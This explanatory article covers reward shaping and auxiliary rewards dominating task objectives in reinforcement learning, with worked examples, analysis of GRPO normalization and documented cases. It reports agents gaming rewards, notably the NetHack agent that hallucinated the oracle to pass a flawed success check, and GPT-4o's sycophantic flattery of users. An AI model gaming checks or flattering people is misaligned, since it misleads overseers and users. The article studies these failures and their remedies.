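# When auxiliary and subgoal rewards come to dominate the task objective in learned agents

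## How an added reward can outweigh the task

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high numbers become more common. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, walking robots and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots.

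The task reward, which much of the literature calls the extrinsic reward, measures what the designer wants done. It often comes late or rarely. A chess program is rewarded only when the game ends, and a robot in a maze only when it finds the exit. An untrained agent may never reach such a reward by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add a bonus for visiting new places or for apparent progress, train one part of the agent to reach an intermediate goal, or train its neural network on an extra prediction task. These additions can help a great deal, but an addition can also dominate, which means that training on it leaves the agent with less task return than it would otherwise have earned. For example, a chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

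### The combined objective

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The aim, as usually stated, is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

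Write J_task(π) for the expected return of policy π in task reward, and J_added(π) for its expected return in added reward. An agent with an addition trains on the sum:

J(π) = J_task(π) + λ J_added(π)

The designer sets the weight λ. (Yu and colleagues weight the two parts by λ and 1 − λ, which differs only in scale.) Suppose a policy gives up d of task return and gains e of added return. This raises the total whenever λe is larger than d. The formula doesn't limit e, so a modest λ alone doesn't prevent the added reward from outweighing the task.

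*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows how intrinsic rewards can outweigh the task. These are added rewards that the agent computes from its own experience, such as a bonus for novelty. The paper's example is a small map with task rewards along the top and novelty bonuses everywhere, since every place is new at the start. An agent can increase its total reward by moving along the bottom corridor, away from the task rewards. The task rewards were not hard to find, so the agent would have done better at the task with λ, the weight on the bonus, set to zero.

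### A goal and a loop

In a smaller example, an agent starts ten steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent also receives an added reward of c on every step, with λ already included, whether it walks towards the goal or circles in a loop. The discount γ is 0.99.

If the added reward c is 0.02 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the goal receives the task reward of 1, discounted over ten steps, plus ten discounted rewards of c. Its return is 0.904 + 0.191, or about 1.10. An agent that circles forever receives c / (1 − γ) = 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.0. The policy that maximizes the combined reward therefore never reaches the goal, and its task return is zero.

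The break-even bonus is c = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 per step. It doesn't depend on the distance to the goal, because the agent collects the same ten bonuses on the way whether it then takes the goal reward of 1 or keeps collecting c per step forever. The goal reward should therefore be compared with the discounted total of the bonuses, which is 2 for a bonus of 0.02, rather than with the bonus for a single step. If only the loop gives a bonus, distance does matter, and the break-even is about 0.009 for a goal ten steps away and about 0.004 for one a hundred steps away.

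If every episode instead stops after 60 steps, circling until the cut-off earns 0.91 while the direct route still earns 1.10, so going to the goal is now better at the same weight that previously favored circling. The weight at which the two plans earn the same amount rises from 0.01 to about 0.025. It therefore makes little sense to call a weight safe without stating the termination rule, which decides when an episode or subtask ends.

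| Plan, at c = 0.02 | Total, no limit | Total, 60-step limit | Task part, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Circle throughout | 2.00 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Circle for 50 steps, then go to the goal | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.55 |

As the last row shows, the best plan under a time limit is to circle for 50 steps and reach the goal on the final one. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) analyse this kind of delay in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, using the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay put for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that then gives a reward of −1 per step. The best policy is to stay put until the last step and then jump, which only an agent that can observe the remaining time can learn. In the loop example, an agent that cannot observe the remaining time and always takes the same action in the same place can follow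 only the first two plans, and the limit makes reaching the goal the better of those.

Even the time limit's effect depends on how the training code handles timeouts. Many designers impose time limits only to give the agent varied experience, although the real task has none. In such cases, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the algorithm add, at a timeout, its estimate of the reward the agent would have received had the episode continued. A simulated hopping robot trained this way on 200-step episodes could keep going for a million steps. But with this estimate added, circling is worth 2.0 again, and the time limit no longer protects against it. Two programs with the same rewards, weight and time limit can therefore have different best policies if they handle timeouts differently.

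*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) contains a similar calculation for imitation learning, where the agent earns reward for resembling an expert. There is no separate task reward, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is not an instance of dominance. In a world of three states, the expert reaches the goal in two steps. A detour repeats the first step, collecting its reward twice. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the direct route earns more than the detour only if the first step's reward is less than about 2% of the last step's. Under the reward formula in common use, it was roughly 63%, about thirty times that limit.

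The sign of the added reward also matters. Kostrikov and colleagues note that per-step rewards with a negative bias commonly lead agents to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. If the loop example had a pit one step away that ended the episode and gave no reward, a penalty of more than about 0.11 per step would make the pit a better choice than the goal.

### A sound task reward can still lose

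The agent in this example receives the task reward for reaching the goal, which is exactly what the designer wants, and an agent that maximized this reward alone would go there directly. Dominance therefore differs from the better-known failure in which the task reward itself measures the wrong thing. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated essay, makes the same distinction, using "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a misspecified proxy and "goal hijacking" for cases where an intrinsic reward displaces a correctly specified goal.

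To distinguish an added reward that outweighs the task from a flawed task reward, one can ask what the best policy would do if λ, the weight on the added reward, were zero. If that policy would do what the designer wanted, the added reward is the problem. Otherwise, the task reward needs repair. Several papers call both problems "reward hacking". They can also occur together, as when an agent given a novelty bonus finds a bug that lets it collect the bonus without limit.

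*Goal Hijacking* also points out that the discounted total of a bounded added reward cannot exceed λ times its largest per-step value divided by 1 − γ, so a large enough goal reward would in principle always outweigh it. This is correct but not very reassuring, because the limit is 100 times the largest weighted per-step reward at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times at γ = 0.999.

### Three routes to dominance

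In the loop, the agent loses task return because it maximizes a sum of rewards, and the added reward changes which policy maximizes that sum. An agent can also lose task return because one of its components is trained on its own subgoal, or because a second training objective alters a network that the policy uses. Both can happen without any change to the reward that the agent as a whole receives.

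Agents usually get subgoals through options. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the option as a course of action that lasts several steps and that the agent can select like a single action. An option has three components: a policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, the option may start in states where a door is present, and the termination condition recognizes an open door. When the option stops, the agent picks another. In the simplest version, stopping depends only on the current state, so an option that should stop after some number of steps needs a version in which stopping can also depend on the option's history.

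That definition doesn't include a reward, so how to train the option's policy is a separate decision. A common choice is to reward the policy for reaching the option's subgoal. The policy can then maximize its own reward and still be bad for the task. Suppose the door option is rewarded for opening the door, and the quickest way to do so is to break the lock, but the task was to leave the building secure. Or suppose the door is stuck and the termination condition is met only when it opens. The agent then keeps pulling until the episode ends. Neither case involves λ, because the option's policy never received the task reward. The damage depends on when the higher level selects the option and when the option terminates.

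An auxiliary loss can move the network away from the best policy for the task without changing which policy is best. It is a second quantity that training reduces alongside the policy's loss, such as the error in predicting the next image, and it is applied to a network that the policy also uses. The hope is that layers that learn to predict the world will also be good for choosing actions. Each training step moves the shared parameters against a weighted sum of two gradients, g_policy + λ g_aux, where each gradient is the direction in which its own loss rises fastest. For a small step, the policy's loss falls in proportion to |g_policy|² + λ (g_policy · g_aux). If the gradients are opposed enough that the second term is negative and outweighs the first, the step makes the policy worse.

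Chen and colleagues faced a related problem in their own design. To save memory, they let two policies, one for task reward only and one for the mixture, share the layers that process images. They warn that updating either policy may then degrade the other, and they added terms to the objective to prevent this. These terms are a precaution and don't show how much harm sharing does.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

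How an added reward outweighs the task in the reward sum is more complicated for language models, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards before using them. Policy-gradient methods, the most common family for training these models, use advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action or response did than some baseline. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers that of responses with negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage's size.

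Proximal Policy Optimization, an older standard algorithm, takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict returns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, 64 of them in that paper's main run, and the reward function scores each one. The advantage of response i is

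A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and every token in the response receives the same value. If there are process rewards, meaning added rewards for the quality of single steps, the algorithm normalizes those, and each token receives the sum for the steps that end at or after it. Either way, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, the advantage says only how a response compares with others to the same prompt.

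Designers who want two things from a model usually add the two rewards, with a weight λ on the second, and put the total through this formula. The weight then no longer reliably sets how much the second reward counts. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards are r_i = 1 + λb_i, where b_i is some small bonus. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ. Only the bonus remains, rescaled to unit standard deviation, so a λ of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a λ of 1.

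*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) derives this cancellation, which is approximate in practice, for a bonus designed to be small. Responses that agreed with the group's majority answer scored 1 and the rest scored −1, and the bonus could shift a score by at most 0.05. But in unanimous groups every response scored 1, so the bonus supplied the whole training signal. The best bonus still raised a small model's average over four mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points compared with the same training without it. A bonus can determine the advantages and still help with the task if it happens to favour better reasoning.

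A brevity bonus is risky when it dominates the training signal. *EFRame* (2025) describes how, when every response in a group is wrong, the shorter ones get positive advantages and training reinforces them. When every response is right, training makes the longer ones less likely because of their length. The paper's own training therefore uses plain binary rewards wherever possible.

An added reward can dominate even when the responses in a group earn different task rewards. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that when the rewards in a sum are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained models to translate English into Japanese, using an accuracy score plus a readability score that penalized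 difficult Japanese words. In one of them, a small Llama model, the readability score dominated so much that the output no longer contained any Japanese. A sample in plain English scored 0.99 for readability.

The formula also discards information about how much a response achieved. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passed one test or two. They also report that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, models often pursue the easy one regardless of how the rewards are weighted. Several remedies normalize each reward separately or make one conditional on another.

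Leaving out the division by each group's standard deviation makes λ matter again, but it does not remove the problem. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, analyses a reward of 1 for a correct answer of at most median length, 0.5 for a longer correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. If 12 of 16 responses are correct and half of those are long, the group mean is 9/16, or 0.56. Every long correct answer scores below that mean, so training makes such answers less likely. The report proves that this begins once more than two thirds of the group is correct, so a weight that was tolerable while the problems were hard becomes too large as the model improves. With a length penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same formula puts the threshold at about 95%.

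### Losing time without changing the goal

An added reward can reduce task return even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards built from a potential function are known to leave it unchanged. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts the proof, along with a later result by Wiewiora, who showed that adding such a reward is equivalent to starting the agent from different initial parameters. If an agent learns from what it tries, a poor starting point can send it in the wrong direction for a long time, and training may end before it recovers.

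If a novelty bonus shrinks with every visit, a loop that collects it eventually yields no reward, and reaching the goal becomes the best choice again. Whether the agent learns this depends on how much training remains and whether its policy has become too fixed to try the path to the goal.

The definition of dominance compares training with the added reward to training without it, so an agent that circles at c = 0.02 is not always a case of dominance. If it would never have found the goal without the bonus, the bonus has not worsened its performance on the task.

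## Documented cases, from curious game players to commercial chatbots

Much of what researchers know about how rewards go wrong comes from accounts of individual cases. DeepMind (2020) collected about 60 cases in which an agent obtained reward without completing the task as its designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved.

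Many of these cases do not show an added reward dominating the task objective. In one DeepMind example, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down. The reward measured the wrong thing, so changing the weight on an added reward would not have helped. To show dominance, researchers would train the same agent on the same task without the added reward and find that it does better. They have rarely done this, and the strength of the evidence varies a good deal among the best-known cases.

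### A bicycle and a soccer ball

The standard early example is the simulated bicycle in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). The agent had to learn to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal at the same time. In the first experiments, it received a shaping reward, an added reward for apparent progress, whenever it drove towards the goal, and no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. (In some later accounts, it circles the goal instead.) About half of each lap headed towards the goal and earned the shaping reward, and the other half carried no penalty.

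Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of states with the goal at one end. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back again gains 1. With no discounting, an agent that keeps doing this earns more than it would by the direct route after little more than a hundred round trips, and it has no reason to stop. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

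A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalized this repair in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They showed that several well-known "bugs" in shaping came from added rewards that do not equal the change in any potential function. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined task.

The bicycle's circling follows from the reward, so it needs little further evidence. It is less clear whether the circling counts as dominance, because an agent trained without shaping might never have reached the goal, in which case the bonus did not hurt its performance on the task.

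The soccer story dates from the same years, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It is an anecdote, and it does not appear in the paper on David Andre and Astro Teller's team for the 1998 RoboCup simulation contest. As people usually tell it, Andre and Teller rewarded a simulated player for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and the player learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. The story is plausible, because a reward per touch with no limit on touches has the same structure as the bonus in the bicycle case.

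*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) contains a scoring rule that would have prevented the problem. Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and mutating the better ones. They scored each team on a ranked list of achievements, scaled so that each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted for at most a thousandth of a point per player, and kicking it for at most a hundredth. A goal counted for one point, and a win was worth 30 points more than a loss. Once a team could score goals, the smaller items had almost no influence on which programs survived.

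The caps matter as much as the ranking, because a player could earn no more than that thousandth of a point per game for approaching the ball, however long it stood there. The team finished in the middle of the standings, below 17 others, with one win, one draw and one loss. Andre and Teller had also given the first generation simple hand-written routines for running to the ball and kicking it, which took about two hours to write. They did not test the ranked list separately, so how much it contributed to the result is unknown.

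Later soccer projects kept the auxiliary rewards but gave them far less weight than goals. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a weight of 1,000 for a goal and 0.05 for the robot's speed towards the ball. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that could run at the ball at one metre per second forever would earn a discounted total of 5 from the speed reward. The robot also cannot run at the ball for long without reaching it, which limits this reward in a way that a reward per touch would not be limited.

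In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), robots learned in simulation to search for the ball without a separate reward for finding it. The behaviour emerged from the soccer task reward.

### A television in the maze

Curiosity bonuses don't require the designer to guess what progress looks like. In the most common version, a second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent earns an intrinsic reward equal to the prediction error. As a place becomes familiar, the error and the reward shrink, so the agent moves on. The method is vulnerable to truly random observations, because even a perfect model cannot predict them and the error never disappears.

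Researchers had long illustrated this with a thought experiment about an agent stuck in front of a television showing noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a version of it in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, and the only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

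Without the television, an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. Agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, but some agents eventually learned to collect the task reward consistently.

People often leave out that last result when they retell the experiment, and it changes what the experiment means. The television clearly caused the delay, because Burda and colleagues compared curious agents with and without it, although they usually averaged only three runs per curve. But the agent with no curiosity bonus scored zero throughout, so a curious agent distracted by a television did no worse at the task, and sometimes did much better. This maze therefore doesn't meet the definition of dominance, though it would if the goal were close enough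 for the agent with no bonus to find.

The problem was also artificial. Burda and colleagues built the maze to produce it because they had not seen it in their experiments on games. Across 48 Atari games, agents trained on curiosity alone, with no task reward, outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75% of games, depending on how the system represented the screen. The researchers attribute this to game designers laying out levels so that exploring them leads to points. In Breakout, for example, knocking out bricks produces increasingly complicated patterns, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity has little to do with the score, and the curious agent could do worse than the random one.

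The oldest remedy for the television predates the experiment by decades. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward an agent for reducing its prediction error over time, an idea now usually called learning progress. If the error in a new corridor falls from 1.0 to 0.2 as the agent explores it, the agent earns 0.8. If the error in front of the television stays at 1.0, the agent earns nothing. This reward signal is noisier because the agent must compare two estimates of its own error made at different times.

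Mavor-Parker and colleagues pursued the same goal differently, with a network that predicts both the next observation and how far off that prediction is likely to be because of randomness. The intrinsic reward is the squared error minus a multiple of this expected error, so a noisy television stops producing reward once the network has learned how unpredictable it is.

The researchers first tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction network kept assigning much larger rewards to the random pairs, while theirs learned to treat both kinds alike. In small grid mazes of four and six rooms, both kinds of curious agent explored well without distractions. When the researchers added a television that responded to the agent's actions, only the agent with the corrected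 reward still explored much of the maze. They measured exploration by the number of distinct states the agent visited, so the results show that the correction restores exploration, but not how much task return it recovers.

Other designs avoid predicting the environment's dynamics. Random Network Distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another whose random parameters never change. The copying error is large for unfamiliar observations and small for familiar ones. Counting visits to each state also avoids the television problem in small grid worlds, but it is impractical where the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice.

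### Atari games that needed little exploration

The clearest evidence that an exploration bonus can reduce task return comes from an experiment. By 2019, many papers had reported record scores from new exploration bonuses, often on one game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent must get through a long sequence of obstacles before scoring any points. But the papers used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so nobody could tell how much the bonuses themselves contributed.

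Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. They tested RND; the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which gives a bonus based on prediction error; and pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens. They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, which uses no bonus and has the agent occasionally take a random action.

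The bonuses helped a great deal on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Every agent with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, and one version of pseudo-counts reached 5,000, while agents with ε-greedy exploration did poorly. The bonuses gave no visible advantage on the other five games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, and on *Gravitar* plain ε-greedy exploration scored much higher.

The bonuses generally did not help on the Atari training set, whose five games are all easy to explore except *Freeway*. Pseudo-counts scored worse than ε-greedy exploration on every game except *Seaquest*, and RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy. The paper's introduction makes the somewhat stronger claim that bonuses "typically hurt performance on the easier Atari 2600 games", but only pseudo-counts did so consistently.

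This fits the definition of dominance well. Ali Taïga and colleagues trained the same learner on the same games with and without the bonus, and on the easy games the agent without it scored higher. They attribute the damage to the bonus "skewing the reward landscape". Another of their comparisons supports this, because more elaborate exploration was evidently not harmful in itself. NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the network's parameters and does not change the reward, consistently matched ε-greedy exploration on these games and occasionally beat it.

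The cause of the damage is less certain. A pseudo-count bonus is one divided by the square root of the estimated number of visits, so it falls to 0.1 after 100 visits and to 0.01 after 10,000. Because the bonus fades slowly, the agents may have spent training time pursuing it without ever settling on a policy that ignored the score. Longer training might have closed the gap.

How far the result generalizes also depends on the weight. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus for its final score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then used the same settings on every game. A smaller weight might have done no harm on *Asterix*. But a designer doesn't know in advance which of these two games a new task will resemble more. Chen and colleagues designed EIPO to remove this difficulty by adjusting the weight during training.

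### Motif and the imaginary oracle

Unlike the Atari bonuses, which contained no knowledge of the games, the reward added by *Motif* comes from a language model that has read about the game. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied the method to NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and levels that differ each time. They showed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which was the better sign. A second, smaller network learned to turn these preferences into a numerical reward. The reward for a message shrinks each time it reappears within an episode, which discourages the agent from repeating the same rewarded event.

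An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored more points in NetHack than an agent trained on the score, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The agent trained on the score tended to rush down into the dungeon, where the monsters soon outmatched it. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, much as a careful human player would.

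The trouble appeared in the hardest task, in which the agent receives a reward of 50 for standing next to a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. No one had made meaningful progress on this task without demonstrations from human players. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues watched it play and saw that it almost never left the first level.

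The agent found a way to complete the task without travelling to the oracle. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, after which every monster looked like a random character. The agent then stood next to a monster without attacking it and waited for it to look like the oracle. Pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearance without using game time, so the agent could keep trying without giving the monster a chance to strike. The environment checked only whether the oracle's symbol was next to the agent's, so it marked the task complete once the monster looked like the oracle.

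| Reward during training | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle reward only | No useful progress; no hallucination strategy |
| Motif's reward only | Cautious play, more fighting and longer survival |
| Both, original prompt to the language model | Hallucinates the oracle on the first level |
| Both, reworded prompt with much the same meaning | Descends through the dungeon to find the oracle |

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because, in their comparisons, the two rewards led to acceptable behaviour separately but not when summed. The agent trained on both earned more task reward than any agent without Motif, so the case does not show that Motif's reward outweighed the oracle reward. The defect was in the task reward, which counted a hallucinated oracle as a real one. An agent trained on that reward alone never became skilled enough to exploit the defect.

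Results with a corrected check support this interpretation. When Klissarov and colleagues counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still performed well, though its success rate was lower. The agent had learned the skills for both solutions from the added reward.

Extra skill doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the reworded prompt also produced an agent able to do the task, and that agent looked for the real oracle. Small differences in the language model's preferences determined which solution the agent learned, but Klissarov and colleagues do not trace how. A designer reading the two prompts would have had little chance of guessing which was safe. The researchers suspected that something similar could happen in chat agents, where developers also combine several rewards.

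### User feedback in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training such models on several reward signals at once. Each signal has its own weight, and they cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

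Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited the flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably amplified the shift.

Adding a reward signal can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. Under a formula Ichihara and colleagues proved for normalized sums, a single reward has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding an uncorrelated reward with the same spread reduces this to about 0.71, and adding another reduces it to 0.58. OpenAI published neither its reward weights nor its training algorithm, so these figures only illustrate how several modest additions could together have an effect that none had alone.

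The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

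The user trials were a weak check for this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such trials, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of feedback. If users reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too, so a check on an added reward needs to measure something that the reward doesn't.

Of the documented cases in commercial products, this one comes closest to dominance, but the evidence for the cause is limited. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It reports no experiment that removed only the feedback signal, and it gives no figure for how sycophantic the model was before or after. The memory and data changes arrived at the same time as that signal, and OpenAI has said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear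 what the task return would be, since the primary signal is itself only one measure of a good answer.

The remedies OpenAI announced change how it reviews and communicates updates, but not how training combines the rewards. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and planned to give more weight to what expert testers notice.

### The goblins

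After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase largely to a reward meant for one small feature.

The goblin case is good evidence that a minor reward applied in one setting can affect behaviour in others. It is weaker evidence that such a reward can reduce performance on the task. OpenAI reports no fall in the accuracy or usefulness of answers. The company concedes that a single goblin could be charming, and it contrasts the habit with faults that show up as a sharp drop in an evaluation score.

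The feature let users choose a personality. Users who selected "Nerdy" got a model instructed to be playful, enthusiastic and wise. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response without that personality. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the model was instructed to use playful language.

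To look for another cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, so the company had been rewarding them without knowing it.

That explained the Nerdy responses but not the goblins in ordinary conversations, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The same network produces both kinds of response, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in the other.

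Reusing the model's own answers could then strengthen the habit. Developers often train later models to imitate responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If some of those responses contain goblins, the later model learns to include them as part of good writing, even if the original reward is gone. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that other creatures had become verbal tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

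The evidence here is better than in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI examined the suspected reward directly and found that it favoured the behaviour. But the link to ordinary conversations is based only on two rates rising together, and something else in training could have raised both. OpenAI does not report a run that removed only the Nerdy reward. Such a run would test the link and show how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much from reused responses.

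OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its users never had the Nerdy personality as an option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppressed the goblins, and published a command for users who wanted them back.

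## Adding only rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The bicycle rode in circles because its designers had added a reward that changed which policy was best. Designers can prevent this by adding only rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged. They then don't have to guess the right weight, because the best policy is the same at every weight. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that simply lowering a bonus until the bad behaviour stops may also remove much of its benefit, and generally doesn't guarantee that the original best policy is best again.

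Rewards with this property come from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state, usually as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the task's rewards and the rules for moving between states. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. It uses a model that interprets images to guide the potential, and revises the potential throughout training.

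*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any reinforcement learning system using feedback from a language model should either turn that feedback into a potential or explicitly justify doing something else. The paper lists Motif, the method behind the NetHack agent, among the methods that don't guarantee the best policy stays unchanged.

### Why the added rewards cancel

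Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the added rewards for its three steps are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line reappears with a minus sign in the next, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. If a policy's combined return is 0.01 below the best possible, its task return is also exactly 0.01 below the best.

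The weight λ also leaves the best policy unchanged, because multiplying F by λ gives the same reward as using the potential λΦ, which the theorem covers too.

In the earlier loop example, the goal is ten steps away and γ is 0.99. The constant bonus can be replaced with a potential that starts at 0 and rises by 0.02 with each step towards the goal, reaching 0.18 one step short of the goal and returning to 0 at the goal. An agent that steps forward from the start gains 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. If it then steps back, it loses 0.02, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.0198. The gain and loss cancel, so the agent earns nothing by repeating the round trip.

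An agent that walks straight to the goal collects a discounted total of 0.164 in shaping reward over its first nine steps. On the last step the potential falls from 0.18 to 0, which after discounting cancels that 0.164. The agent's return is therefore 0.904, all from the task reward, while an agent that circles gets 0. Both returns would be the same if the potential were a thousand times larger.

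Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can still contain steps with a positive added reward. Suppose the potential is −0.02 times the distance to the goal, which makes it −0.20 at the start. An agent that stands still there receives 0.002 per step, or a discounted total of 0.20 if it never moves. But an agent that walks to the goal receives the same total in added reward, plus the task reward, so standing still brings no advantage.

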